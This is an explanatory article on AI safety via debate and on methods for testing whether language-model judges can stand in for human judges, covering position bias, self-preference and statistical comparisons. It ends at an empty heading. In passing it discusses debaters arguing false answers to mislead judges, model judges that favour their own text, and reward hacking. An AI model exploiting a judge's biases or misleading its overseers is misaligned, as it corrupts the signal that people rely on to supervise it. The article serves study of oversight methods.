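# Testing AI judges of debates against human judges

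## What a debate judge does and why models took on the role

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for the supervisor to check directly. Two debaters, usually copies of one language model, argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge reads the exchange and picks an answer. The judge can be a person or another language model. Researchers at OpenAI proposed the method in 2018 with human judges in mind, and the early experiments on written debates used people. Since 2023, language models have done much of the judging because they are cheap and fast. Researchers can test whether people would reach the same verdicts by having people and models judge the same debates.

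### One debate, from question to verdict

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had writers argue over science-fiction stories and asked other people to judge the arguments with only a few minutes to look at the story. One question was about the main concern of an alien ship with human passengers. The correct answer was delivering the passengers unharmed to the ship's masters, and the wrong answer was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters.

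The writer on the correct side quoted the ship's machine, which begs the passengers not to hurt themselves because its masters would be displeased, and pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The writer on the wrong side quoted the same plea as evidence that someone wanted the captives undamaged, as a bounty hunter would. In the counter-arguments, the second writer accused the first of leaving out the trap the masters had set, and quoted a line about rabbits in a snare. The first writer quoted the machine's assurance that its masters only wished to question and examine the passengers. Both writers quoted from the story, so the judge had to work out what the quotations supported. The judge then moved a seven-point slider toward one answer, or left it in the middle to abstain. The experimenters already knew the correct answer, called the ground truth, and could score the verdict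 against it.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) gave the judge a larger part. Judges began by giving a probability for each answer. They never saw the story, so in 91 percent of debates these first probabilities were between 45 and 55 percent. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. In later rounds the judge could question them, and each replied in at most 750 characters, up to 250 of which could be verified quotations. After each round the judge revised the probabilities and chose whether to continue, and the final probabilities were the verdict.

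The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability they assigned to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time they prolonged the debate. Before that deduction, a judge who ended at 90 percent on the correct answer lost about 0.15 points, one who ended at an even split lost exactly 1, and one who ended at 90 percent on the wrong answer lost about 3.3. Over many debates, such a rule rewards judges for reporting what they really believe.

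### What the verdict is for

The researchers in these experiments know the answer and use the judge's verdicts to evaluate the debate procedure. When debate is used as intended, the supervisor has to rely on the verdict because nobody knows the answer, except perhaps the debaters.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses a limit of human feedback. A person can recognize a good backflip by a robot without being able to perform one, but can't reliably reward good answers if the flaws in bad ones are too subtle to notice. The paper proposes using a second system to look for those flaws. Two agents see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each agent is trained to win as often as it can.

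In one example, two debaters argue over where a traveler should go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only needs to be able to assess the final point of the exchange, without fully comparing the two places.

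Debate depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They hoped that where this holds, the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. They called the claim empirical, something to test in each setting.

They also gave a theoretical reason for hope. Suppose an algorithm H replaces the human judge and can only perform checks that take polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. Working alone, H can settle the class of questions known as P. If one agent can supply a piece of evidence x, H can also settle questions that depend on whether some x makes H(q, x) accept, and the class grows to NP. When an opponent, Bob, can reply, Alice wins only if there is an x such that H(q, x, y) accepts for every reply y he could make. With a polynomial number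 of alternating turns, the class grows to PSPACE, which covers every question a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

A debate about counting prime numbers shows how little work the judge has to do. Alice states how many primes there are up to some huge number and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is false too, and Bob names a half with a false count. Alice splits that half again, Bob again names a false part, and they continue until they reach a single number, which takes about forty steps for a range up to a trillion. The judge does some addition and subtraction and tests whether that one number is prime.

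The judge in this argument never makes a mistake, but people do. Irving and colleagues worried in particular about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. They argued that debate needs judges above some threshold of competence, and left open whether people reach it.

A judge's mistakes matter most when its verdicts serve as a training signal, because they shape the answers an agent can later give without any debate. A current example is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, in which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model to write solutions to mathematics problems and also to criticize them. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes favored the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

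### Making the judge weaker, and leaving out the opponent

Debate is meant for systems that are more capable than their judges, so an experiment needs a gap between the two. Irving and colleagues suggested showing the agents something the judge cannot see, which gives them more information instead of better reasoning. In their own test, two agents saw a handwritten digit, while the judge, a small image classifier, saw only the few pixels they revealed. The classifier named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time when given six random pixels. When an honest agent and a liar picked the six pixels between them, and the liar had to commit to a false digit beforehand, the honest agent won 88.9 percent of the games. The first debates in this literature therefore had a machine as the judge, though nobody proposed it as a substitute for a person.

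Hiding a story from the judge applies the same idea to language. The gap it creates between debater and judge is clean but narrow, because a debater can help just by passing along the right quotation. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage shrinks once the judge can read the passage, which suggests that part of the gain comes from retrieving evidence. Hiding the text is also less reliable with a model judge, because the stories are in the public domain and, as Michael and colleagues warned, the model may have seen them in training.

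The alternative is to show the judge everything and use a less capable judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 for the debaters and models with lower benchmark scores as judges. Experimenters cannot lower a person's ability in this way, so for the human judges the researchers chose scientific and technical topics unfamiliar to most people.

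A second comparison isolates the opponent's contribution. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. They choose the adviser's answer at random, so it is wrong half the time. They designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which people's ratings of a model's outputs become its reward. If raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this method trains a model to give answers that sound right, even if they are false.

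Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, which few real systems would do. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledged this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, and also examined cases in which the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen. Judges followed it about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued against it, judges caught the wrong choices much more often, but they also rejected more of the correct ones.

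### How the role passed from people to models

The first results with people were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words. Some saw only the story, some also saw short extracts chosen by the writers, and some saw the extracts together with an argument for each answer. The extracts improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. The alien-ship debate comes from the follow-up, which found that counter-arguments did not help either. Under the simpler of two payment schemes, judges were right 74.8 percent of the time without any arguments and 72.2 percent after reading both rounds, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

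Michael and colleagues got better results with longer debates, a fully hidden story and experienced debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team. Judges reached 84 percent accuracy in debates between people and 74 percent in consultancies with a human consultant. Under the scoring rule, the average judge in consultancy would have scored higher by tossing a coin at the start. When GPT-4 argued instead, the difference disappeared, with 78 percent for debate and 80 percent for consultancy. The study's 19 participants produced 413 sessions from February to August 2023.

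In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) used a model as the judge and its preference between the two answers directly as the debaters' reward. He also trained the judge on questions with known answers, which raised its accuracy from 73.1 to 77.7 percent. A judge that saw no arguments still scored about 67 percent, so hiding the story from the judge had not reduced it to guessing. Radhakrishnan listed experiments with human judges among the next steps.

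In 2024, Kenton and colleagues went furthest in using models as judges, describing them as "stand-ins for human judges". They ran nine tasks with 128 questions each, covering reading comprehension, mathematics, logic, general knowledge and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models of varying strength judged, including Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy across the tasks. The results were mixed when debate was compared with a judge answering the question alone. Debate helped most judges when the text was hidden from them, although they did better still when they could read it themselves. On text questions with nothing hidden, judges weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing, and the weakest of them did worse with a debate than without one.

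Those mixed results have two possible explanations, and a study with only model judges cannot separate them. Debate may offer little when nothing is hidden from the judge, or the models may be poor at judging debates in particular. Kenton and colleagues suspected that training had prepared the models to answer questions directly, and that weighing two opposing arguments was unfamiliar to them. They named the absence of human judges as a limitation and called for studies that include them.

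The 2024 study used models as judges because they cost less and allowed faster iteration. It made about five million model calls. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used both human and model judges, and the human judging alone took over a thousand hours of paid work. Training raises the demand further, because every practice debate needs a verdict and people usually label too slowly to keep up with a changing model. Irving and colleagues foresaw this shortage in 2018 and proposed training a model to predict human verdicts. The judges in the 2024 study, however, were general-purpose models following written instructions, and nothing in their preparation ensured that they would decide a debate as a person would.

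### Error, noise and bias

How much it matters that a model replaces a human judge depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes. For example, if a teacher gives the same essay a B on Monday and a C on Thursday because of tiredness, the error is noise. It has no consistent direction, so averaging many readings removes most of it. If the teacher gives long essays higher marks whatever they contain, the error is bias. Averaging doesn't remove it, because every reading inflates the mark in the same way. A second teacher with the same bias will agree with the first, and pupils who notice will start to pad their essays.

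Debate judges can be both noisy and biased. Averaging eight votes, as in the 2026 training experiment, reduces noise but not any bias the votes share, and training rewards a debater for exploiting that bias. Human judges can be biased too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories in which one side sometimes used manipulative rhetoric, such as padding or needless jargon. The rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. Overall accuracy can hide such a bias, because the rhetoric helps the correct side in some debates and hurts it in others.

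A model judge could therefore be as accurate as people and still reward different tricks. Debate could also help human judges without helping model judges as much. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while most of the weaker models they tested showed no comparable gain. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had already proposed checking their learned judges by showing the same debate to the model and to a person. For the general-purpose models that now do much of the judging, the same check also helps show whether a result obtained with a model judge would hold for a person.

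## How to compare human and model judges on the same debates

A judge swap gives a model a debate that a human has already judged, or the reverse, and keeps everything else the same. The verdict can also depend on the instructions, the order of the sides, and chance variation from one reading to the next, so a good design holds each of these constant or measures its effect.

### The steps of a judge swap

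Researchers first generate and store the debates, then show every judge the same transcripts. Carro and colleagues, for example, generated debates on 100 questions in advance and drew on them for both human and model judges.

Next, researchers give human and model judges the same instructions, including the question, any background or warnings, and the form of the answer. If people may abstain but models have to choose, the two sets of verdicts don't measure the same thing. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) compared models with people who had rated debate speeches on a scale of 1 to 5, and based the models' prompt on the instructions those people had received.

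Researchers also balance the debates, so that side A is right in half of them and each side comes first equally often. Without balance, a judge that favors one side can seem more accurate than it is. A judge that always picks A scores 50 percent on a balanced set, but 80 percent if A is right four times out of five. Khan and colleagues warned that an unbalanced set could inflate a model's accuracy relative to that of people, who showed little position bias in their debates.

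A single verdict from each judge reflects both noise and bias, so the researchers collect several. Suppose a person would pick A on nine out of ten readings of a debate. Two of that person's verdicts would agree only 82 percent of the time, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A model that agreed with the person 82 percent of the time would therefore agree with them as often as they agree with themselves.

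Researchers can have a model judge the same debate repeatedly, but a person remembers it, so researchers usually ask several people instead. Sternlicht and colleagues had 15 human ratings for each speech. They measured the agreement between pairs of people who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches, then replaced one member of each pair with a model and measured agreement again. If agreement doesn't fall, the model agrees with a person about as much as another person does.

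Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five models judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Each model judged every pair in both orders, and judged 500 of the pairs two more times. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached the same result in every repetition, but its verdicts were consistent across the two orders for only 85.8 percent of the pairs. A judge can therefore be perfectly repeatable and still have a position bias, which repeating the same prompt can't reveal because the order of the answers doesn't change.

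Han and Kim had only one human vote for each pair. When several models disagreed with that vote, the researchers couldn't tell whether the models shared a bias or the voter had chosen poorly.

Finally, the researchers compare the verdicts debate by debate, because two judges with the same overall accuracy may be wrong about different debates, and their errors may favor different sides.

### Swapping the judge, the order or the answers

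Experimenters also swap the order of the sides and which answer each debater defends. These swaps test for different things than swapping the judge does.

| What changes | What stays the same | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | The arguments and their order | The difference between two judges |
| The order of the sides | The judge and the arguments | One judge's position bias |
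| Which answer each debater defends | The judge, the question and the debaters | The debaters' skill, apart from how easy each answer is to defend |

Khan and colleagues swapped the order by moving the answer and speeches under A to B, and those under B to A, without changing any of the arguments. This works well when the debaters write each round at the same time. If they take turns, the second speaker has already replied to the first, so the swap puts the reply before the speech it answers. Carro and colleagues had their debaters write simultaneously, partly because earlier work had found that taking turns could favor the second speaker.

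Swapping which answer each debater defends requires a new debate with new arguments. Khan and colleagues did this to compare debaters of different strength. A debater who wins 70 percent of the time with the easier answers and 40 percent with the harder ones averages 55 percent, which is a fairer measure than either figure alone. But comparing a person's verdict on the original debate with a model's verdict on the new one would not be a judge swap, because the two judges would have read different arguments.

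### When the judge takes part in the debate

A judge swap works best when the debate would have gone the same way whoever was judging. Interactive debates don't meet this condition. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the debaters could see the judge's questions and current probabilities, so the judge helped shape the transcript.

A model that judges such a transcript afterward reads answers to the human judge's doubts, and it may also read that judge's opinion. When Khan and colleagues trained a model judge on these debates, they deleted the human judge's last message because judges often wrote which answer they were leaning toward. In their own interactive debates, the model's confidence matched its accuracy better than in fixed debates. They thought this was probably because the model could read the human judge's messages.

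This problem has no simple fix. If the researchers delete all the judge's messages, the debaters seem to answer questions that nobody asked. The length of the debate is also still a clue, since a judge who stops after one round may have found the case easy. If the model asks its own questions instead, this tests it fairly as an interactive judge, but on a different debate. A difference between the verdicts could then come from the questions or from how each judge weighed the answers.

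Another option is to have a third party ask the questions. In one version of their consultancy experiment, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo question the consultant, and people judged the finished transcript. For debate, the simplest solution is to leave the judge out until the debate is over. Khan and colleagues found that people were equally accurate with fixed and interactive debates.

### A worked example

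Suppose a person and a model each judge the same 200 debates, where side A is right in 100 and side B is right in the other 100. The person picks A in 80 of the debates where A is right and in 20 of those where B is right. The model picks A in 90 of the debates where A is right and in 30 of those where B is right. The person is right in 80 + 80 = 160 debates and the model is right in 90 + 70 = 160, so both are 80 percent accurate.

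Suppose also that the model alone is right in 25 debates and the person alone is right in another 25. McNemar's test is designed for paired results of this kind. It leaves out the debates in which both judges were right or both were wrong, because these can't favor either judge, and checks whether the rest split more unevenly than coin tosses would. If one judge alone is right b times and the other alone is right c times, the test statistic is

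χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c).

Here b and c are both 25, so the statistic is zero and the test detects no difference in accuracy. The judges could still differ, because with 50 disagreements in 200 debates, the data are compatible with a true gap of up to about 7 percentage points in either direction.

The same test can compare the sides that the judges chose, without considering which side was right.

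| | Model picks A | Model picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person picks A** | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| **Person picks B** | 35 | 65 | 100 |
| **Total** | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The model alone picks A in 35 debates and the person alone picks A in 15, so the statistic is now (35 − 15)² / 50 = 8.0. If neither judge favored A more than the other, a split at least this uneven would occur about five times in a thousand (p ≈ 0.005). Both tests use the same 50 disagreements. Because the model picked A more often, it had ten more correct verdicts than the person when A was right and ten fewer when B was right, which left their overall accuracy equal.

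Cohen's kappa measures how closely two judges agree. The person and the model agree in 85 + 65 = 150 debates, or 75 percent, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. The person picks A half the time and the model picks it 60 percent of the time. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would agree on A in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 percent of debates and on B in 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 percent, for a total of 50 percent. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

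κ = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5.

Kappa doesn't measure the direction of the disagreements. If each judge had been the only one to pick A in 25 debates, instead of 35 and 15, kappa would still have been 0.5. Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. Two judges who each pick A in 90 percent of debates, and agree in 90 percent, have a kappa of only 0.44, because they would agree in 82 percent by chance. Sternlicht and colleagues found a similar effect with scores from 1 to 5. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher kappa with people than the larger Llama-3.1-70B, although the larger model's ranking of the speeches was closer to people's. The researchers' explanation was that kappa tends to be higher for models whose scores have a similar distribution to people's.

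### Separating skill from lean

Signal detection theory separates how well a judge can tell two cases apart from how readily the judge reports one of them. In the example, the judge has to detect the debates in which A is right. The hit rate H is the share of those debates in which the judge picks A, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of the other debates in which the judge also picks A. The function z converts each rate into a distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84. The two measures are then

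sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

Higher sensitivity means the judge is better at telling the cases apart. A criterion of zero means the judge leans toward neither side, and a negative criterion means the judge leans toward A.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Person** | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |
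| **Model** | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 1.81 | −0.38 |

By these measures, the model is slightly better than the person at telling right answers from wrong ones, but its bias toward A cancels the advantage. With the same sensitivity and no bias, it would have judged about 82 percent of the debates correctly.

The small difference in sensitivity depends on the assumptions behind the formulas. *Judging the Judges* (2024) uses a simpler calculation, which assumes that a judge reaches the right verdict with some fixed probability and otherwise falls back on a habit. In the example, both judges have a 0.6 probability of reaching the right verdict without relying on habit. In the remaining cases, the person picks A half the time and the model picks it three-quarters of the time. By this measure the judges are equally skilled, but the model still leans toward A. Such habits can differ widely, as they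 did among the paper's own judges, which had to mark answers as correct or incorrect. Mistral-7B and JudgeLM-7B had similar probabilities of reaching the right verdict without relying on habit, 0.70 and 0.68. In the remaining cases, Mistral-7B marked an estimated 87 percent of answers correct and JudgeLM-7B only 19 percent.

The standard formulas for sensitivity and criterion also assume that the strength of the evidence varies equally in both kinds of case. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three models in 168,000 trials on factual questions and found that this assumption failed for all three. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, also changed both sensitivity and criterion, so a model's apparent lean may depend partly on its settings.

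### Working out whose bias it is

In the example, the known answers show that the model leans toward A and the person doesn't. Without them, a judge swap would show only that the model picks A in 60 percent of debates and the person in 50 percent. If A is right half the time, the model leans toward A by 10 percentage points and the person has no lean. If A is right 60 percent of the time, the model has no lean and the person leans toward B by 10 points. If A is right 55 percent of the time, the model leans toward A by 5 points and the person leans toward B by 5 points.

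Let t be the share of debates in which A is right, and let b(M) and b(H) be the model's and the person's biases toward A. The model picks A at a rate of t + b(M) and the person at a rate of t + b(H). Subtracting the second rate from the first leaves b(M) − b(H). A judge swap therefore reveals only the difference between the two biases, and any bias the judges share cancels out. If both favored the longer argument by 15 points, the swap would show no difference.

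One way to find out which judges are biased is to compare each one separately with the right answers. This works only if the feature under study, such as argument length, is unrelated to which side is right. Longer arguments may deserve to win more often if the right side usually has more evidence. Where no right answer is known, agreement with people can't replace it. In Han and Kim's study, two inexpensive models agreed with the human voters more closely than two larger models did, but the researchers noted that this didn't make their verdicts more correct.

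If a judge sees every debate in both orders, you can measure position bias without an answer key. Each argument comes first exactly once, so a judge with no position bias will pick the first side half the time, whichever side is right. Any consistent departure from half is the judge's position bias.

Balancing the order doesn't undo all the effects of position bias, though. In *AI-AI Bias*, a study of whether models prefer model-written text, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) gave an example of how position bias can hide a preference. Suppose a model automatically picks the first item in 80 percent of cases. In the other 20 percent, it considers the content and chooses the model-written text 90 percent of the time. Over both orders, it will choose that text in only 58 percent of cases. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, found this effect in later data from the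 same project. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions over human ones 63 percent of the time overall, but 83 percent of the time among products for which it made the same choice in both orders.

Researchers can also alter one irrelevant feature and measure how much the choices of human and model judges change. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, showed people and models pairs of short passages, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau and one by GPT-4, and asked which better matched a given style. Some judges saw true labels and others saw the labels reversed. People chose the GPT-4 passage 47.8 percent of the time when it was labeled correctly and 61.5 percent when it was labeled as human-written. Models chose it 29.8 percent of the time with the correct label and 64.1 percent with the reversed one.

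The passages were the same in both conditions, so the change in each group's choices reflects that group's own bias. The change was 13.7 points for people and 34.3 for models. With only true labels, the experiment would have shown that models chose the GPT-4 passage 18 points less often than people did, but not that people had the same kind of bias.

The alteration must not change anything that should affect the verdict. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), researchers replaced words with synonyms to disguise which model had written an answer. The synonyms could also have made the answers worse, so the researchers tested judge models that had written neither answer. The changes affected these models' verdicts less than the verdicts of models judging their own work. On 500 examples, people also rated the original and altered versions as equal in quality.

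### Crossing authors with judges

A model judge may give higher scores to model-written text because it favors such text, or because the text is better. The crossed design helps separate these explanations by having both people and models judge texts by both people and models. If S is the average score for each combination, the difference-in-differences is

[S(model judge, model text) − S(model judge, human text)] − [S(human judge, model text) − S(human judge, human text)].

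Suppose model judges give model text an average of 8 out of 10 and human text 6, while human judges give 7.5 and 6.5. The model judges favor model text by 2 points and the human judges by 1, so the difference-in-differences is 1 point. Comparing scores within each kind of judge removes the effect of one kind scoring everything higher, and subtracting one gap from the other then removes differences in quality that both kinds recognize.

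Raw scores can mislead. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), differences in the quality of the work and two judges that gave inflated scores made models appear to favor their own work. Sternlicht and colleagues found that five model judges rated debate speeches by GPT-4.1 above speeches by expert human debaters. They had no human ratings of the GPT-4.1 speeches, so the fourth average in the formula is missing. The speeches may have been better, or the model judges may have rated them higher than people would.

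Laurito and colleagues did collect human choices. Their models chose between two products or two papers, one described by a person and the other by a model, and research assistants made the same kind of choice. Each choice already compares the person's writing with the model's, so the first subtraction is unnecessary. GPT-4 chose the option GPT-4 had described 88 percent of the time for products and 77 percent for papers, while the research assistants chose it 28 and 60 percent of the time. The researchers concluded that the models were biased in the product experiment but left the question open for papers, where people also preferred GPT-4's abstracts.

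The percentages for people and models were calculated slightly differently. The assistants could answer that they had no preference, and those answers count in their totals, whereas the models' totals leave out invalid answers. Without the "no preference" answers, the assistants' figure for papers rises to about 65 percent, and the gap with GPT-4 narrows from 17 points to 12. The gap for products remains very large.

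Like a simple judge swap, the crossed design measures the models' bias relative to people's. If people dislike the style of model-written text, their dislike will look like favoritism by the models. Laurito and colleagues also acknowledged that the models might be better than people at choosing products.

The formula can mislead if the two kinds of judge use the scale differently. In Sternlicht and colleagues' data, the model Qwen-72B gave human speeches about 4 points out of 5, as people did, but it gave speeches by the old model GPT-2 only about 1.5, almost two points less than people gave them. The difference-in-differences is therefore close to −2. This more likely reflects harsher scoring of weak speeches, whoever wrote them, than a strong bias against machine-written text, because strong model judges also preferred GPT-4.1's speeches to human ones.

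In the later data from Laurito and colleagues' project, the same five models served as both authors and judges. Żatuchin's reanalysis of those data splits the share of choices that went to the model-written text into four parts: an overall average, an effect for the author, an effect for the judge, and an extra term γ when the author and judge are the same model. The estimate of γ was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so there was no clear evidence that models preferred their own text. But every model chose products with GPT-4's descriptions at least 77 percent of the time, while people did so 36 percent of the time. Comparing the model judges only with one another would not have revealed how much their shared preference differs from people's.

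Favoritism toward a judge's own model family does appear elsewhere. *CompanionBench* (2026), which tests chatbots as emotional companions, measures how far a judge's score for each conversation exceeds the average of the other judges' scores. It then subtracts the judge's average excess for unrelated models from its average excess for models by its own maker. GPT-5.1 favored its maker's models even after the researchers left out conversations with GPT-5.1 itself.

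When two copies of one model debate, a judge's preference for a particular author can't decide the verdict, because both sides have the same author. That preference can affect the verdict when two different models debate, or a person and a model.

### What can distort the comparison

The human judges in an experiment may not represent people in general, so findings about them apply first to people like those who took part. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people and kept 21, partly based on how well they agreed with one another. They didn't use the correct answers to select judges, but the selection probably still made the human judges look more consistent than the original group. Six of the 19 participants in Michael and colleagues' experiment were members of the research team, and most of the others were student debaters. Laurito and colleagues called their human baseline preliminary because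 it came from a few research assistants, not shoppers.

One model doesn't represent all models either. Han and Kim compared five model judges' rankings of nine chatbots with the ranking from human votes. On a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship, the models' results ranged from 0.17 to 0.89.

Memory affects human and model judges differently. To check whether a model already knows an answer from its training, researchers can ask each judge for an answer before showing the debate. Without a debate, model judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment were right only 48 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. Some of the model judges Carro and colleagues tested were right more than 90 percent of the time before reading a debate, which left little room for debate to help.

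People may remember questions from earlier rounds of the same study, so Khan and colleagues never gave the same human judge two questions about one story, and had only 200 usable questions for all the human experiments. They could reuse questions freely with models, which they tested on a separate set of 400. A fair comparison has to use the questions that both people and models answered.

Prompt wording can change a model's verdicts too. Sternlicht and colleagues found that asking for an explanation before the score slightly improved agreement with people for most of the larger models but reduced it for some smaller ones. Han and Kim fixed their prompt before collecting the main verdicts, so they couldn't choose a wording that gave convenient results. But they used only one prompt, and the models' reasoning settings differed. GPT-6 Luna, the model that agreed least with people, ran with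 its reasoning turned off, while the two larger Anthropic models ran with low-effort reasoning. Han and Kim couldn't tell whether Luna's low agreement came from the model or from the setting. Haverals and Martin repeated their model experiment with two other pairs of labels and found a similar bias each time, so the bias didn't depend on the original wording.

Treating many verdicts on one debate as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If one debater makes an unusually poor argument, every judge of that debate will see it. Suppose that the 200 pairs of verdicts in the worked example had come from only 20 debates, with ten pairs for each. If m is the number of verdicts per debate and ρ is the correlation between them, the effective sample size is approximately

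n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With a correlation of 0.5, the 200 pairs provide about as much information as 36 independent ones, a reduction by a factor of 5.5. As a rough correction, dividing the test statistic of 8.0 by the same factor gives about 1.5, which could easily occur by chance.

Carro and colleagues used a version of McNemar's test that treats related verdicts as a group, for example when several people had discussed a debate in the same room. Han and Kim estimated their uncertainty by repeatedly resampling answer pairs, keeping all the verdicts on each pair together. In Żatuchin's analysis, the choice of unit changed the conclusion. A calculation based on individual choices put the models' apparent preference for their own text 3.9 standard errors above zero. But results for each combination of author and judge varied much more than that calculation assumes, and using the combination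 as the unit gave a p-value of 0.14.

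## Three views on whether a model can stand in for a human judge

Researchers hold three broad views on whether a model can replace a human judge. On the substitution view, models are good enough to replace people because they usually agree with them, cost far less and may judge better. On the difference view, people and models respond to debate differently, so results from one kind of judge don't apply to the other. On the testing view, human judgment is itself biased and can't be the standard, so both kinds of judge need tests with known answers or deliberate manipulations.

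### The substitution view

The best-known evidence for this view comes from evaluating chatbots, not debates. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had six models answer 80 questions, each with a follow-up. They asked GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, which of two answers was better. On the initial questions, before the follow-ups, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85 percent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81 percent of the time. The common claim that model judges agree with people about 80 percent of the time comes from this study.

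The researchers called human evaluation the "gold standard" but said it was very slow and costly. A model is faster and can write out its reasons for people to inspect. When a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed them GPT-4's judgment. People called it reasonable in 75 percent of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34 percent.

The agreement figures leave out ties. GPT-4 read each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers counted a tie whenever its verdict changed with the order. Leaving out ties therefore removed about a third of the comparisons, made up of the verdicts most affected by position bias and other close calls. With ties included, both agreement rates were lower, but GPT-4 still matched people. GPT-4 agreed with people 66 percent of the time and people agreed with each other 63 percent of the time, while random verdicts would agree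 33 percent of the time. Agreement was 70 percent when the two chatbots were similar and nearly 100 percent when they were very unequal. Two copies of one model argue about equally well, so debates between them probably resemble the harder comparisons.

Zheng and colleagues also found that wrong answers could mislead GPT-4 when it graded elementary mathematics problems that it could solve on its own. In a test with ten questions, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 of 20 when it first solved each problem and then saw its own solution while grading. This weakness matters for debate because a debater on the wrong side tries to mislead the judge in the same way, and on a hard question the judge may have no reliable solution of its own.

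Researchers still use the same kind of comparison to justify model judges. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which checks models' responses for violations of a rubric, the model judge agreed with human annotators 86.7 percent of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 88.9 percent of the time. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports that agreement between model judges and experts fell within the range of agreement among the experts, and treats this as support for using the models at scale.

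Such results may not hold for every kind of text. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about German law, includes a formal test of whether a model can replace a randomly chosen human reviewer, with a pass mark of 0.5. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on solutions written by people and zero on solutions written by models, when measured against one expert's grades. The reviewer sample was small, but the difference is relevant because AI debates consist entirely of model-written text.

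The results also depend on which people the model has to match. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one model's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from two groups. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.61 with three experts, but only between 0.03 and 0.07 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so noise doesn't explain the gap. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the model's scores did, so the two groups also differed from each other.

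A separate argument for substitution is that models may be more accurate than people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) found that model judges with personas based on the study's human participants were right more often than the participants were. The paper concluded that such judges could help supervise the most advanced AI systems.

This argument partly conflicts with the argument from agreement, because a model that is more accurate than a person must sometimes disagree with them. Suppose a person is right in 70 percent of debates and a model agrees with that person in 85 percent. If each debate has only two possible answers, one of the judges is right whenever they disagree. The model could therefore be right in anywhere from 55 to 85 percent of the debates, and we can't tell where in that range it falls from the agreement rate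 alone.

### The difference view

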